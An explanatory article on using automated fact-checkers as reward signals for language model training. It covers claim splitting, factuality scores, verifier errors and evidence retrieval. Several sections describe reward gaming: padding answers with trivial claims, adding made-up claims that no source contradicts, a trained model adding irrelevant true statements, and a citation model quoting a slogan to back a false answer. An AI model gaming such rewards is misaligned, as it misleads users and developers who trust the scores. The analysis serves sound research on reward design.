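# Automated fact-checkers as reward signals for language models, and how reliable they are

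## Why factual accuracy is hard to reward

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that is sometimes false. To reduce these falsehoods, developers can train a model, called the policy, using an automated system, called the checker, that scores each answer for factual accuracy. The score serves as the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The part of the checker that judges whether a statement is correct is the verifier, usually another language model. This kind of reward can go wrong because the verifier makes mistakes, or because its verdicts, even when correct, are about something other than what the developers wanted.

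Suppose a user asks who Yo-Yo Ma is. One answer says only that he is a cellist. A longer answer says he is a flutist who was born in Paris in 1951, moved to New York as a child, and studied at Juilliard and Harvard. The longer answer makes six claims, or single checkable statements. Four are true and two are false, since Ma was born in 1955 and plays the cello. Both errors come from a machine-written biography in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023). The longer answer gives more correct information but also contains errors, so it isn't obvious which answer should score higher.

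If the checker makes no mistakes, factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that the checker judges supported, is 100% for the short answer and 67% for the long one. Counting true claims instead puts the long answer ahead, four to one. A third rule adds a point for each true claim and subtracts *p* points for each false one, which gives the short answer 1 and the long answer 4 − 2*p*. The long answer scores higher only if *p* is below 1.5, and the facts about Ma don't determine what *p* should be. All three rules also treat the wrong birth year and the wrong instrument as equally bad, which few people asking who he is would accept.

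### Truth, support, honesty and usefulness

Much of the difficulty comes from conflating four properties of an answer: whether it is true, whether a given document supports it, whether it agrees with what the model "believes", and whether it is useful to the person who asked.

Checkers mostly measure whether a claim is supported, and a supported claim can still be false. In 2022 DeepMind built GopherCite, a model that answers questions and backs each answer with a verbatim quotation from a web page. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) reports that when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Human raters marked this false answer as both plausible and supported. The researchers also ran the model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer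 falsely because of a common misconception. Raters found 59.3% of its answers both plausible and supported, but only 22.2% both truthful and informative. The parent model, without this training, had scored 21.2% on the second measure, so training on support barely improved truthfulness.

Menick and colleagues attribute part of the gap to raters who had no instructions for handling satire and fiction, which better instructions could presumably fix. The rest looks harder to remove. If no web page states that Red Bull does not make wings grow, the model has nothing to quote in support of the true answer, but it can still quote the slogan in support of the false one. The model did well when asked how much of their brain people use, a topic on which debunking articles exist.

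A statement can also be true without support. In summarisation research, *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses the term "factual hallucination" for correct information that is missing from the source document. How common this is depends on the task. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) found that more than 70% of single-sentence news summaries contained some hallucination, and that over 90% of the material summarisers had added from outside the article was wrong, so lack of support was a good sign of falsehood in that task. It would be a less reliable sign if the model had broad knowledge and the checker had few documents.

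That 2020 paper also separated two kinds of hallucination. An *intrinsic* hallucination distorts information in the input, and an *extrinsic* one adds information that a reader could not infer from the input. Language models that answer from memory may have no input document, so *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) redefines both terms. Its intrinsic hallucinations are inconsistent with the input context, while its extrinsic ones are inconsistent with the model's training data, and the input neither supports nor refutes them. Neither kind is the same as a factual error. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023 and, late in 2024, it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics. The answer is wrong, but it isn't a hallucination because it matches the training data. If a model instead reads a document placing the 2024 Games in Cape Town and reports from it that they took place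 in Paris, the correct answer is a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

The distinction is hard to apply in practice because few checkers can search a model's training data. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) try to reduce extrinsic hallucination, but their verifier compares each answer with pages retrieved from the web. They call the result a proxy for factual correctness, and that description fits nearly every reward of this type.

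Honesty is whether a model's statements match its beliefs, while accuracy is whether those beliefs match the facts. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to deceive. The test first puts the model in a situation that rewards a false statement about some fact, such as drafting a press release, then asks it about the same fact three times in neutral terms. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie. Across 27 models of that period, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). The verdicts came from an automated pipeline that agreed with manual labels 86.4% of the time, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

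A factuality reward depends only on the statement and the evidence, so it penalizes an honest mistake as much as a lie and gives full marks to a lucky guess. Training on it could well make a model more accurate, but that alone is no reason to call the model more honest.

When a model is scored only on accuracy, usefulness is the quality most easily lost. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, gave that reply to 49% of the questions under one prompt. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to browse the web before answering, and found that 75% of its answers were true but only 54% were both true and informative. Longer answers can fail less obviously, by staying accurate while drifting away from the question. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) asked a model in training who Leon Wildes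 was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. They also imagine an extreme case in which a model recites the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question and scores very well for both precision and detail.

### How a score changes a model

Training needs a rule for turning scores into changes in the policy's probabilities. Most of the methods start from one objective. For prompts *x* and responses *y*, the policy π_θ should maximise

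$$\big(\text{average of } r(x,y)\big) \;-\; \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where *r* is the reward and π_ref is the reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The second term is the KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ). It grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the reference model, and the coefficient β sets its strength. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reason for it: a learned reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it has seen, and the penalty keeps the policy near that text. The same argument presumably covers a fact-checker, whose known error rates come from tests on ordinary answers.

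Offline training uses a dataset that the checker has scored once, beforehand. Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, is the usual offline method. It takes pairs of responses to the same prompt, a chosen one *y_c* and a rejected one *y_r*, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

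where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the chosen response, relative to the reference model, by more than that of the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues derive this from the objective above, so β still controls the drift even though no separate penalty appears. DPO never uses the size of a factuality score, only which of two responses scored higher. It also gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks the other way round. A pair that the checker has labelled backwards may therefore pull harder as the policy gets better at telling the two apart.

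Online training scores fresh responses from the current policy. Its common method here is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy writes a group of *G* responses, the checker scores them, and each response *i* gets an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

where *r_i* is the response's own reward, *m* is the average of the group's rewards and *s* is their standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The group average replaces a second network, often about as large as the policy, that older methods trained to predict the expected reward. The price is a large number of samples, because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the advantage is entirely a matter of how a response compares with its peers. *DeepSeekMath*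 drew 64 per question.

If one of four responses earns a reward of 1 and the other three earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal, however good or bad the responses are. Some versions, including the one used by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation.

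GRPO adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term, and its coefficient varies widely between papers. *DeepSeekMath* set it at 0.04. Chen, Asai and colleagues used 0.001 for the larger of their two models and 0.003 for the smaller. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning with tools, drops the penalty. Its scores come from a rule-based verifier that checks against a known correct answer, which arguably leaves the policy less to exploit.

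### A reference answer and a biography

In mathematics, the reward can be a single line of code. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines it as 1 if the output is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, a computer runs the submitted code and compares its behavior with the expected behavior. Both checks take little compute and cover everything the user asked for.

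No such comparison is possible for a biography, because nobody has a complete list of the true and relevant statements about a person. A checker can mark what an answer contains but has no dependable way to mark what it omits, so the one-line answer about Yo-Yo Ma gets a perfect score. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues add that using a strong language model to judge the whole answer does not solve the problem either, since such a model is prone to the same hallucinations.

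Human fact-checkers could do this work, but they are slow and expensive. Tian and colleagues cite about nine minutes for a professional to check one short machine-written biography, and about $2,000 for a set of 505. *DeepSeekMath* trained on some 144,000 questions with 64 responses each, or about 9.2 million responses in one pass through the data. At those rates, checking that many biographies would take about 1.4 million hours and cost around $36 million. Factuality training can use far fewer prompts, but online training needs verdicts during the run, and people cannot check responses that quickly.

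### Two ways for a verifier to err

Automation brings in a verifier that makes mistakes, and the mistakes come in two kinds. Suppose a verifier rules on 100 claims, of which 80 are true (the numbers are invented):

| | Verifier passes the claim | Verifier fails the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 72, correct | 8, **false rejection** |
| Claim is false | 5, **false acceptance** | 15, correct |

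The false-rejection rate is the share of true claims that fail, here 8 in 80, or 10%. The false-acceptance rate is the share of false claims that pass, here 5 in 20, or 25%. Subtracting both rates from one gives the index J, here 0.65. The verifier's estimate of factual precision is 77%, only three points below the true figure of 80%, even though 13 of its 100 verdicts are wrong. The two kinds of error partly cancel in the average, but not for the individual answers that training compares.

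In the group of four responses above, suppose the one success is the only correct response, and the verifier now wrongly accepts a second. Both accepted responses get an advantage of +1, and the other two get −1. The false response's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1, while the correct response's advantage falls even though the response itself hasn't changed.

Whether a verifier's verdict counts as an error depends on whether the verifier is supposed to judge support or truth. If it accepts the "wings" claim because the slogan page supports it, the verdict is defensible as a judgment of support but wrong about truth. Published error rates for verifiers therefore mean little unless the reader knows which of the two the human annotators labeled.

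### From human raters to automatic checkers, 2021 to 2025

The first systems in this line relied on people to check answers. For WebGPT, in December 2021, OpenAI collected about 21,500 comparisons in which a person read two answers to a question, each with references that the model had gathered, and marked which was better. OpenAI then trained a network, called a reward model, to predict those preferences and score new answers. Nakano and colleagues had the model provide references because raters find it much easier to judge whether sources support a claim than whether an arbitrary claim is true, and they agree more often. They also noted that this procedure encourages a model to pick references that raters will find convincing, even when those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

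GopherCite followed in March 2022 with 33,242 rated pairs of answers. Like the raters, its reward model was given only the passage that the policy quoted, so it could not detect when the rest of the page contradicted the quotation. The reward model's scores could also be used to choose which questions to decline. When the system declined the lowest-scoring third of a set of factual questions, the share of its remaining answers that raters found plausible and supported rose from 80% to 90%.

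In 2023, automatic claim scorers took over from human raters. FActScore, the best known of them, splits an answer into claims and checks each one against Wikipedia. That November, Tian and colleagues used such scores to build preference pairs for DPO without human labels of factuality.

Online training on factuality scores began in 2025, with the first version of the paper by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues and, in October, the paper by Chen, Asai and colleagues. By then, online training on mathematics and code had produced "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, and these models made factual errors more often. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues measured the hallucination rate, here the share of claims judged incorrect, on six sets of questions that call for long answers. It was 10 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for its non-reasoning counterpart,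 and 13 points higher for QwQ-32B. They suspect that training aimed at logical tasks had neglected factuality, which is consistent with the comparison but not proved by it. To use their checker in online training, they first had to speed it up, and they cut the time to verify a response from about two minutes to less than five seconds.

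## Splitting an answer into claims and scoring them

Verification is slow because most checkers handle an answer one claim at a time. A language model lists the answer's claims, usually working sentence by sentence. It rewrites each claim to stand alone, for example by replacing "he" with "Yo-Yo Ma", and drops any that evidence couldn't settle, such as opinions and advice. The verifier judges each remaining claim, and a formula combines the verdicts into one score. The score depends on the list as much as on the verdicts, because every listed claim counts, even one that should have been left out.

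### Three definitions of a claim

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) defines its unit, the atomic fact, as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. Whole sentences were too coarse because 40% of those in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported facts. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, splits everything in the answer into atomic facts, including opinions, and leaves pronouns as they are. This does limited harm in a biography because the verifier checks every fact against the Wikipedia page of one known person.

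The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) extended the method beyond biographies in 2024. It checks claims with a search engine. A search for "his film credits" would be useless, so a language model first rewrites each claim to name what it refers to. The model then judges whether each claim is relevant to the question, and SAFE discards those that aren't. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) tested this relevance check on five texts and found that it removed 11% of 211 claims, and that more than half of the removed claims were relevant. Song, Kim and Iyyer examined about two dozen removed claims, and their own method competes with SAFE.

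VeriScore extracts only "verifiable claims", each describing a single event or state with the details, such as time and place, needed to identify it. It treats "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" as one claim, where finer splitting would produce three. VeriScore gives the extractor the question and up to four neighbouring sentences instead of rewriting claims afterwards. It extracted 2.08 claims per sentence from GPT-4's biographies and 0.03 from its short stories, roughly the contrast one would hope for between factual writing and fiction.

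| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One piece of information | One piece of information | One event or state, with its details |
| Context | None | Separate rewriting step | Question and neighbouring sentences |
| Leaves out | Nothing | Claims judged irrelevant | Opinions, advice, fiction |
| Score | Precision | F1 at K | F1 at K |

Three raters compared claim lists from SAFE and VeriScore and chose SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. The comparison was a little unfair to SAFE, because Song and colleagues ran it without its relevance check and asked raters to choose the list with the least unverifiable content, which VeriScore was built to produce. The result is good evidence that VeriScore filters out unverifiable material, but weaker evidence that its final scores are more accurate.

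### From verdicts to a score

If an answer *y* contains *N* claims and the verifier finds *S* of them supported, its factual precision is

$$P(y) = \frac{S}{N}$$

A model's FActScore is the share of supported claims in each answer, averaged over all its answers. Refusals are excluded, so the 14% of biographies that ChatGPT declined to write in the original test did not affect its score of 58%.

Precision also doesn't measure how much an answer says. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca and Vicuna, two open models from 2023, both scored about 40%, although Vicuna's biographies contained 46 claims on average and Alpaca's contained 17. If anything, precision favours shorter answers. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and found that precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at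 500. They attribute most of the decline to the model running out of facts it can state reliably.

Recall, the natural complement to precision, is the share of the facts an answer should include that it does include. Computing it requires a complete list of those facts, which nobody has. Min and colleagues give the example of a high-precision biography of Mary I of England that includes the facts that she became queen and that she was excluded from the succession, but omits how she was restored to it.

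SAFE and VeriScore substitute a number for the missing list. They choose a constant *K*, the number of supported claims that earns full recall, and take the harmonic mean of precision and this makeshift recall:

$$R_K(y) = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K(y) = \frac{2\,P(y)\,R_K(y)}{P(y)+R_K(y)}$$

with a score of 0 if no claim is supported. As long as *S* is no larger than *K*, this simplifies to 2*S*/(*N* + *K*), which makes the role of *K* easier to see. Take the two answers about Yo-Yo Ma, one with a single true claim and one with four true claims out of six. VeriScore's *K* for biographies is 26, which gives the short answer 2/27, or 0.07, and the long one 8/32, or 0.25. With *K* set to 1, the short answer scores 1.0 and the long one 0.8. The choice of *K* alone has flipped the ranking.

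Published choices of *K* vary a lot. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims per response, across all the responses being compared. This is 32 for LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers, and 11 for ordinary chatbot conversations. *FactAlign* (2024) uses 100 for LongFact questions. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of *supported* claims instead. The choice of *K* can change a score substantially. In the LongFact results that Bang and colleagues summarise, GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 with *K* at 64 and 66.4 with *K* at 178.

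Using a median also makes each model's score depend on the other models in the comparison. If several of them write long responses, *K* rises and a concise model scores lower even though its answers haven't changed. Song and colleagues concede that F1 at K favours longer outputs. They attribute the gap between two versions of GPT-3.5, which score 43.5 and 56.0, to length, since the first writes about nine sentences per response and the second sixteen.

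Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reject the constant. They call it "semi-arbitrary" and argue that the median number of claims in models' answers doesn't estimate how many a complete answer would contain. The figures above support this main objection. They also say that recall can exceed 1, but VeriScore's published formula caps it at 1. They report the number of supported claims alongside precision, which lets whoever designs the reward decide how to trade detail against precision.

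### How the claim list changes the result

Suppose an answer says that Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in California in 1995, when the correct year is 1993. VeriScore treats this as one claim and scores it 0 out of 1. A checker that splits it into the founding, the place and the year scores it 2 out of 3. Both scores are reasonable, but used as rewards in training, they would penalize the same error very differently.

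Splitting answers into finer claims can have little effect on their average score. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (*CORE*, 2024) replaced FActScore's splitting prompt with one that produces finer claims, and the precision of ordinary biographies by Mistral-7B, a small open model, went from 54.0% to 53.9%. The scores of individual answers may have changed more.

Very fine splitting creates claims that nobody meant to make. SAFE extracted four claims from a remark that Longwood House is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. The first, "Longwood House is a place", passes even if the praise is baseless. Coarse claims are harder to verify. The claims that Song and colleagues extracted from answers to everyday "explain this to me" questions averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for FActScore's biography claims, and long claims are often judged inconclusive because the evidence covers only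 some of their parts. VeriScore counts inconclusive claims as unsupported, so a true but complicated statement can lower the score as much as a false one.

Splitting can also remove context that a claim needs. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, FActScore checks the claim "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" without any indication of which film. The claim was true, because the original biography was about the actor Lanny Flaherty and the film was *The Devil's Advocate*.

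Shared names cause a subtler error. An answer might say that Michael Jordan won six NBA championships and taught computer science at Berkeley. Each claim is true of a different Michael Jordan, and a web search will support both, but no one person did both. A checker restricted to the basketball player's Wikipedia page would probably catch the error. The FActScore biographies can't be used to measure how often this happens because, as Jiang and colleagues explain, the dataset includes only people who correspond to a single Wikipedia page.

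True claims can mislead even when they concern the right person. "The patient started a new drug on Monday. On Tuesday she died" suggests that the drug killed her. Both claims would still be true if she had died in a bus accident, but listing them separately loses the juxtaposition that made them misleading. The link can also be explicit, as in a sentence Song and colleagues discuss, which says that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. Evidence for the victory and for the reputation doesn't establish that one solidified the other. Min and colleagues warn that FActScore may not suit text containing intentional or implicit deception.

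### Padding

The simplest way to exploit precision is to add easy claims. An answer with 6 supported claims out of 10 scores 0.6. Adding ten trivial truths, such as "she is a person" and "she has a name", raises the score to 16 out of 20, or 0.8, without correcting any of the four errors.

The general rule follows from the formula. If the verifier would accept a new claim with probability *q*, adding it changes the expected score from *S*/*N* to (*S* + *q*)/(*N* + 1), which is an increase exactly when

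$$q > \frac{S}{N}$$

So adding a claim raises precision whenever its chance of acceptance exceeds the current score. A model can therefore improve its score by adding false claims that the verifier usually accepts and leaving out true ones that it usually rejects. The threshold rises with the score, but trivial claims always clear it. Adding seventy of them would raise the same answer's score from 0.6 to 0.95.

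F1 at K encourages padding more than precision does while the answer has fewer than *K* supported claims. In that range, the same algebra gives a threshold of *S*/(*N* + *K*), half the current F1 score. With *K* at 26, the original answer scores 0.33, so adding any claim with more than a one-in-six chance of acceptance raises the expected score. Adding the ten trivial claims raises the score to 0.70. Once the answer has *K* supported claims, recall stays at 1 and the threshold for precision applies again.

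Jiang and colleagues showed that padding can inflate FActScore. They fine-tuned two models on biographies made up of uninformative statements ("Adil Rami exist as a person") or of one fact paraphrased repeatedly. GPT-2, a 2019 model with little knowledge of anyone, scored 82.2% with uninformative biographies, compared with 54.0% for Mistral-7B with ordinary ones. In another test, they falsified about half of the supported claims in good biographies and then appended padding. Fewer than ten extra sentences raised the corrupted versions' scores above those of the originals. The experiments show that padding can exploit the metric, but the models learned to pad from examples, so it remains unclear whether training with the score as a reward would lead a model to do the same.

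### Selecting informative claims with Core

Jiang and colleagues propose a remedy called Core, which runs after splitting and before verification. It weights each claim by how informative it is and selects the set with the greatest total weight, under two conditions. No selected claim may entail another, which removes paraphrases, and at least a chosen share must follow from their source sentences, which guards against splitting errors.

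The weight comes from a list of statements that are true of almost anyone, such as "X is a person", "X breathes" and "X is famous". For a claim *c*, it is

$$w(c) = \min_{h}\big(-\log p(c \mid h)\big)$$

where *h* runs through the list and a language model estimates *p*, the probability that *c* is true given *h*. If X is a person, it is nearly certain that X exists, so that claim's weight is close to zero. Core subtracts a small constant from every weight, which makes the weights of such claims negative and keeps them out of the set. In the padding example, all ten trivial claims would go and the score would return to 0.6.

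| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

With Core, padding no longer raises the score in any of these cases, or in geography, entertainment or medicine. But Core also lowers the scores of ordinary answers, by under two points for geography and entertainment and by twelve for medicine, from 83.4% to 71.3%. It is hard to say whether the medical drop is a correction or a mistake, because Jiang and colleagues had no human labels showing which claims deserved to count. They judged Core by whether it lowered the scores of text they had designed to be bad.

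Some of the loss probably comes from partial credit. In one example, a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins splits into four nested claims, from "Michael Collins was a pilot" up to his role on Apollo 11 in 1969. Core keeps only the most specific claim, since it entails the rest. If the year were wrong, ordinary splitting would score the sentence 3 out of 4, and Core would score it 0 out of 1.

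Core also needs a list of trivial claims for each subject area, and it relies on other models to judge entailment. Swapping one entailment model for another hardly changed the scores of ordinary biographies (correlations of 0.98 or more), but a policy in training might produce stranger text. Core filters out trivial and repeated claims, but not irrelevant ones. It would keep a long list of distinct, informative facts about immigration law unless the developers switched on an optional relevance check. Jiang and colleagues tested Core as a metric and did not train a model against it.

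### Checking the whole answer at once

The alternative is to score the whole response at once. Splitting is slow. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that VeriScore turns an average response of 14 sentences into 23 claims, which takes about 60 model calls and searches and about 100 seconds. Chen, Asai and colleagues instead use a binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR), which gives the verifier the question, the whole response and the retrieved documents in a single pass. The reward is 0 if the verifier finds anything in the response that contradicts the documents, and 1 otherwise. Binary RAR processed responses two to four times as fast as VeriScore.

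Padding an answer with true claims doesn't help here, because they can't make up for even one contradiction. But every flawed answer also gets the same score. Min and colleagues had argued against this kind of strictness because it gives zero both to an answer that is two-thirds right and to one that is 90% wrong. A GRPO group in which every response contains an error therefore provides no learning signal, even if one response has a single slip and the others are mostly invented.

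Longer answers are also more likely to miss the reward. If each claim independently had a 98% chance of passing, an answer with 10 claims would earn the reward 82% of the time and an answer with 50 claims only 36% of the time. The reward itself does not favour more detailed answers. Chen, Asai and colleagues rely on the KL penalty to keep the policy close to its original behaviour.

A verifier that reads the whole answer still has the context, so it could in principle detect that two sentences are about different Michael Jordans. It is less likely to detect the problem in the example of the patient and the drug, because no document contradicts either sentence. Individual errors are also easier to overlook in long answers, which was one of the original reasons for splitting them.

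Looking for contradictions is also a weaker test than looking for support. When Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with search results, the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and left 42% undecided. VeriScore fails the undecided claims, while a rule based on contradictions passes them. Reading full web pages, as Binary RAR does, may not settle many more, since Song and colleagues checked the full pages for 15 undecided claims and could verify only one. If no page mentions a detail about an obscure person, that detail would therefore fail under VeriScore and pass under Binary RAR, whether it is true or invented.

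## Finding evidence for a claim

Whether a checker finds a page about an obscure person depends on its search method and the documents it searches. The checker forms a query, searches a collection of documents, splits the documents into passages, ranks the passages and passes the top few to the verifier. The verifier usually receives no other evidence, so a passage missed by the search can't affect the verdict.

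### From a claim to a few passages

The simplest query is the claim itself, but one query can miss evidence spread over several pages. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The founder of Acme was born in France". Verifying it takes three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The third passage shares only the word "France" with the claim, so a checker may need to find the name Alder first and then search for it.

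A search can match words or meanings. BM25, the standard word-matching method, ranks passages by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. Dense retrieval converts the query and each passage into lists of numbers and compares those, which lets it match "doctor" with "physician". Hybrid retrieval merges the two rankings. Pavlíček and colleagues score each passage *d* by

$$\sum_{L} \frac{1}{60 + r_L(d)}$$

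where *r_L(d)* is its position in ranking *L*, counting from zero. A passage that comes third in both rankings scores 2/62, or 0.032. One that tops a single ranking and is missing from the other scores 1/60, or 0.017.

Passage length varies between systems. Pavlíček and colleagues split Wikipedia into two-sentence passages, *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) uses four sentences, and Binary RAR uses 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Short passages can leave out the sentence that names the person they describe, while long ones fill the verifier's limited space with irrelevant text. Many systems then apply a reranker, a slower model that reads the claim and a passage together. Pavlíček and colleagues rerank at most 40 passages and pass up to eight to the verifier.

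The test of this procedure used a full copy of Wikipedia, with 5.4 million pages and 20.8 million passages. A single hybrid search found all the evidence that human annotators had marked for 109 of 128 claims, while BM25 alone did so for 86. But across all 193 Wikipedia claims, including 65 that the annotators considered undecidable, BM25 led to 118 correct verdicts and hybrid search to 115. Letting the model decide whether to search again required between two and eleven model calls per claim and brought no reliable gain.

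The model in those tests was small (9 billion parameters) and had no special training in search. *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a verifier to search, and reports gains of up to 30% on one accuracy measure. Verifiers may therefore be able to learn to search better, though this training improved the verifier itself, not a policy that it scores.

### Where to search

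| | Fixed Wikipedia copy | Live web search | Pages cached per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Subjects with a Wikipedia page | Widest | A few pages on the prompt's topic |
| Freshness | Date of the copy | Usually current | Date of caching |
| Cost | No search fees | One or more searches per claim | Searches once per prompt, before training |
| Repeatability | Same documents every time | Results can change | Same documents throughout training |

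Zhao and colleagues combined the first two in BAFE (Bi-level Atomic Fact Evaluation). BAFE checks each claim against a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support the claim, BAFE rewrites the claim so it makes sense on its own, sends Google one query and reads the titles and snippets of the top five results. SAFE sends Google five queries for every claim and reads the snippets of the top three results each time.

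On biographies, BAFE cost $0.067 and took 7.17 minutes per response, while SAFE cost $0.493 and took 28.70 minutes. BAFE also agreed with human annotators slightly more often. FActScore, using a single Wikipedia page, was the cheapest and fastest at $0.021 and 0.67 minutes, but agreed with the annotators least. At those rates, scoring eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts would cost about $540 with BAFE and $3,900 with SAFE. Without parallel processing, it would take about 960 hours with BAFE and 3,800 hours with SAFE.

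Extra searches can even hurt. SAFE rejected the correct claim that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations, after its searches kept returning a snippet that put "50 nominations", the film's total from all awards, next to "Academy Awards". BAFE's single search found the right number. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of searches, because BAFE also consults Wikipedia first, reads titles and removes some misleading text from the results.

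Live search can also return outdated information. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) asked AI search services about 90 public web pages and compared their answers with control answers. Anthropic's service gave 20 stale answers, compared with 3 misses by the control. The differences for OpenAI, Google and xAI were too small to be conclusive. These services write answers for users, so a checker that calls a search engine directly may get different results.

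Binary RAR uses pages cached before training. Chen, Asai and colleagues searched Google with a reference answer to each prompt, saved up to ten pages and discarded prompts with fewer than three. Without the cache, eight responses with 23 claims each would need 184 live searches per prompt at one query per claim, or 920 at five. But because the searches used the reference answer, the saved pages may not cover what the policy writes. Discarding prompts with few pages also removes many of the obscure subjects on which a model is most likely to invent details.

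A verifier's verdicts can change even when the documents are fixed. Pavlíček and colleagues ran the same 293 requests through their verifier twice, with random sampling switched off, and got a different verdict for 20 of them. They suspect the server's reuse of stored computations but did not establish the cause. In GRPO, such a change could give two equally accurate responses different rewards.

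### When the evidence settles nothing

A checker needs a rule for claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. VeriScore fails such claims, while Binary RAR passes them. *LongSearchEval* (2026) separates pages it could not open from pages that don't support a claim, which is sensible because a timeout isn't evidence about whether the claim is true. But even when every page loads, the evidence may not settle the claim.

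In an invented example, a village doctor named Anna Keller trained in Zurich and opened a clinic in 1874. One answer correctly gives the year the clinic opened, and another wrongly says she trained in Vienna. No available page mentions when the clinic opened or where she trained.

| Rule | True claim: clinic in 1874 | False claim: trained in Vienna |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only what is supported | Fails, a false rejection | Fails, correctly |
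| Penalise only what is contradicted | Passes, correctly | Passes, a false acceptance |
| Leave undecided claims out | Not counted | Not counted |

No rule can distinguish these two claims. On undecided claims like them, J is zero for the first two rules, because one rejects them all and the other accepts them all. If the search found a page about Keller's studies in Zurich, both rules would judge the Vienna claim correctly.

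Which rule makes fewer mistakes depends on what share of the undecided claims are true. If 30% are true, the support rule misjudges 30% of the undecided claims and the contradiction rule misjudges 70%. That share probably varies a lot with the subject and the model, and a checker can't measure it directly.

The rules also create different incentives. Suppose an answer has six supported claims, two contradicted and two undecided. The share of supported claims is 0.60, the share of uncontradicted claims is 0.80, and the share of supported claims among those decided is 0.75. Adding one more undecided claim lowers the first score to 0.55, raises the second to 0.82 and leaves the third unchanged. The support rule therefore discourages a model from writing about poorly documented subjects, even when its claims would be correct, while the contradiction rule rewards made-up claims that no source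 covers. Under Binary RAR, an undecided made-up claim neither raises nor lowers the score of an answer that already passes.

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained a model using the share of its claims that retrieved documents did not contradict as the reward. They expected this to reduce noise from failed searches, because every response gets the same reward if every retrieved document is irrelevant. But the model exploited the reward by adding true but less relevant statements.

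All these rules assume that the verifier can recognise insufficient evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues tested this with the 65 undecidable Wikipedia claims. When the verifier could search only about 50 selected passages, which contained nothing on the subject of most of these claims, it got 49 of the 65 right. When it could search all of Wikipedia, it got 14 right. In 48 of the 51 errors it labelled the claim supported or refuted, and the other three were technical failures. On the 128 claims with marked evidence, it got 101 right in both conditions.

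A page on the right subject thus seems to be enough for the verifier to give a verdict, even if the page doesn't show whether the claim is true. Pages that the annotators never saw may settle some of the 65, but probably not enough to explain such a large drop. If the verifier finds contradictions that aren't there, a contradiction rule is stricter than it looks.

### Missing, outdated and misleading pages

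Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how bad evidence affects automated fact-checkers. None of the experiments described below used the resulting verdicts to train a model, so the effect on training remains unknown.

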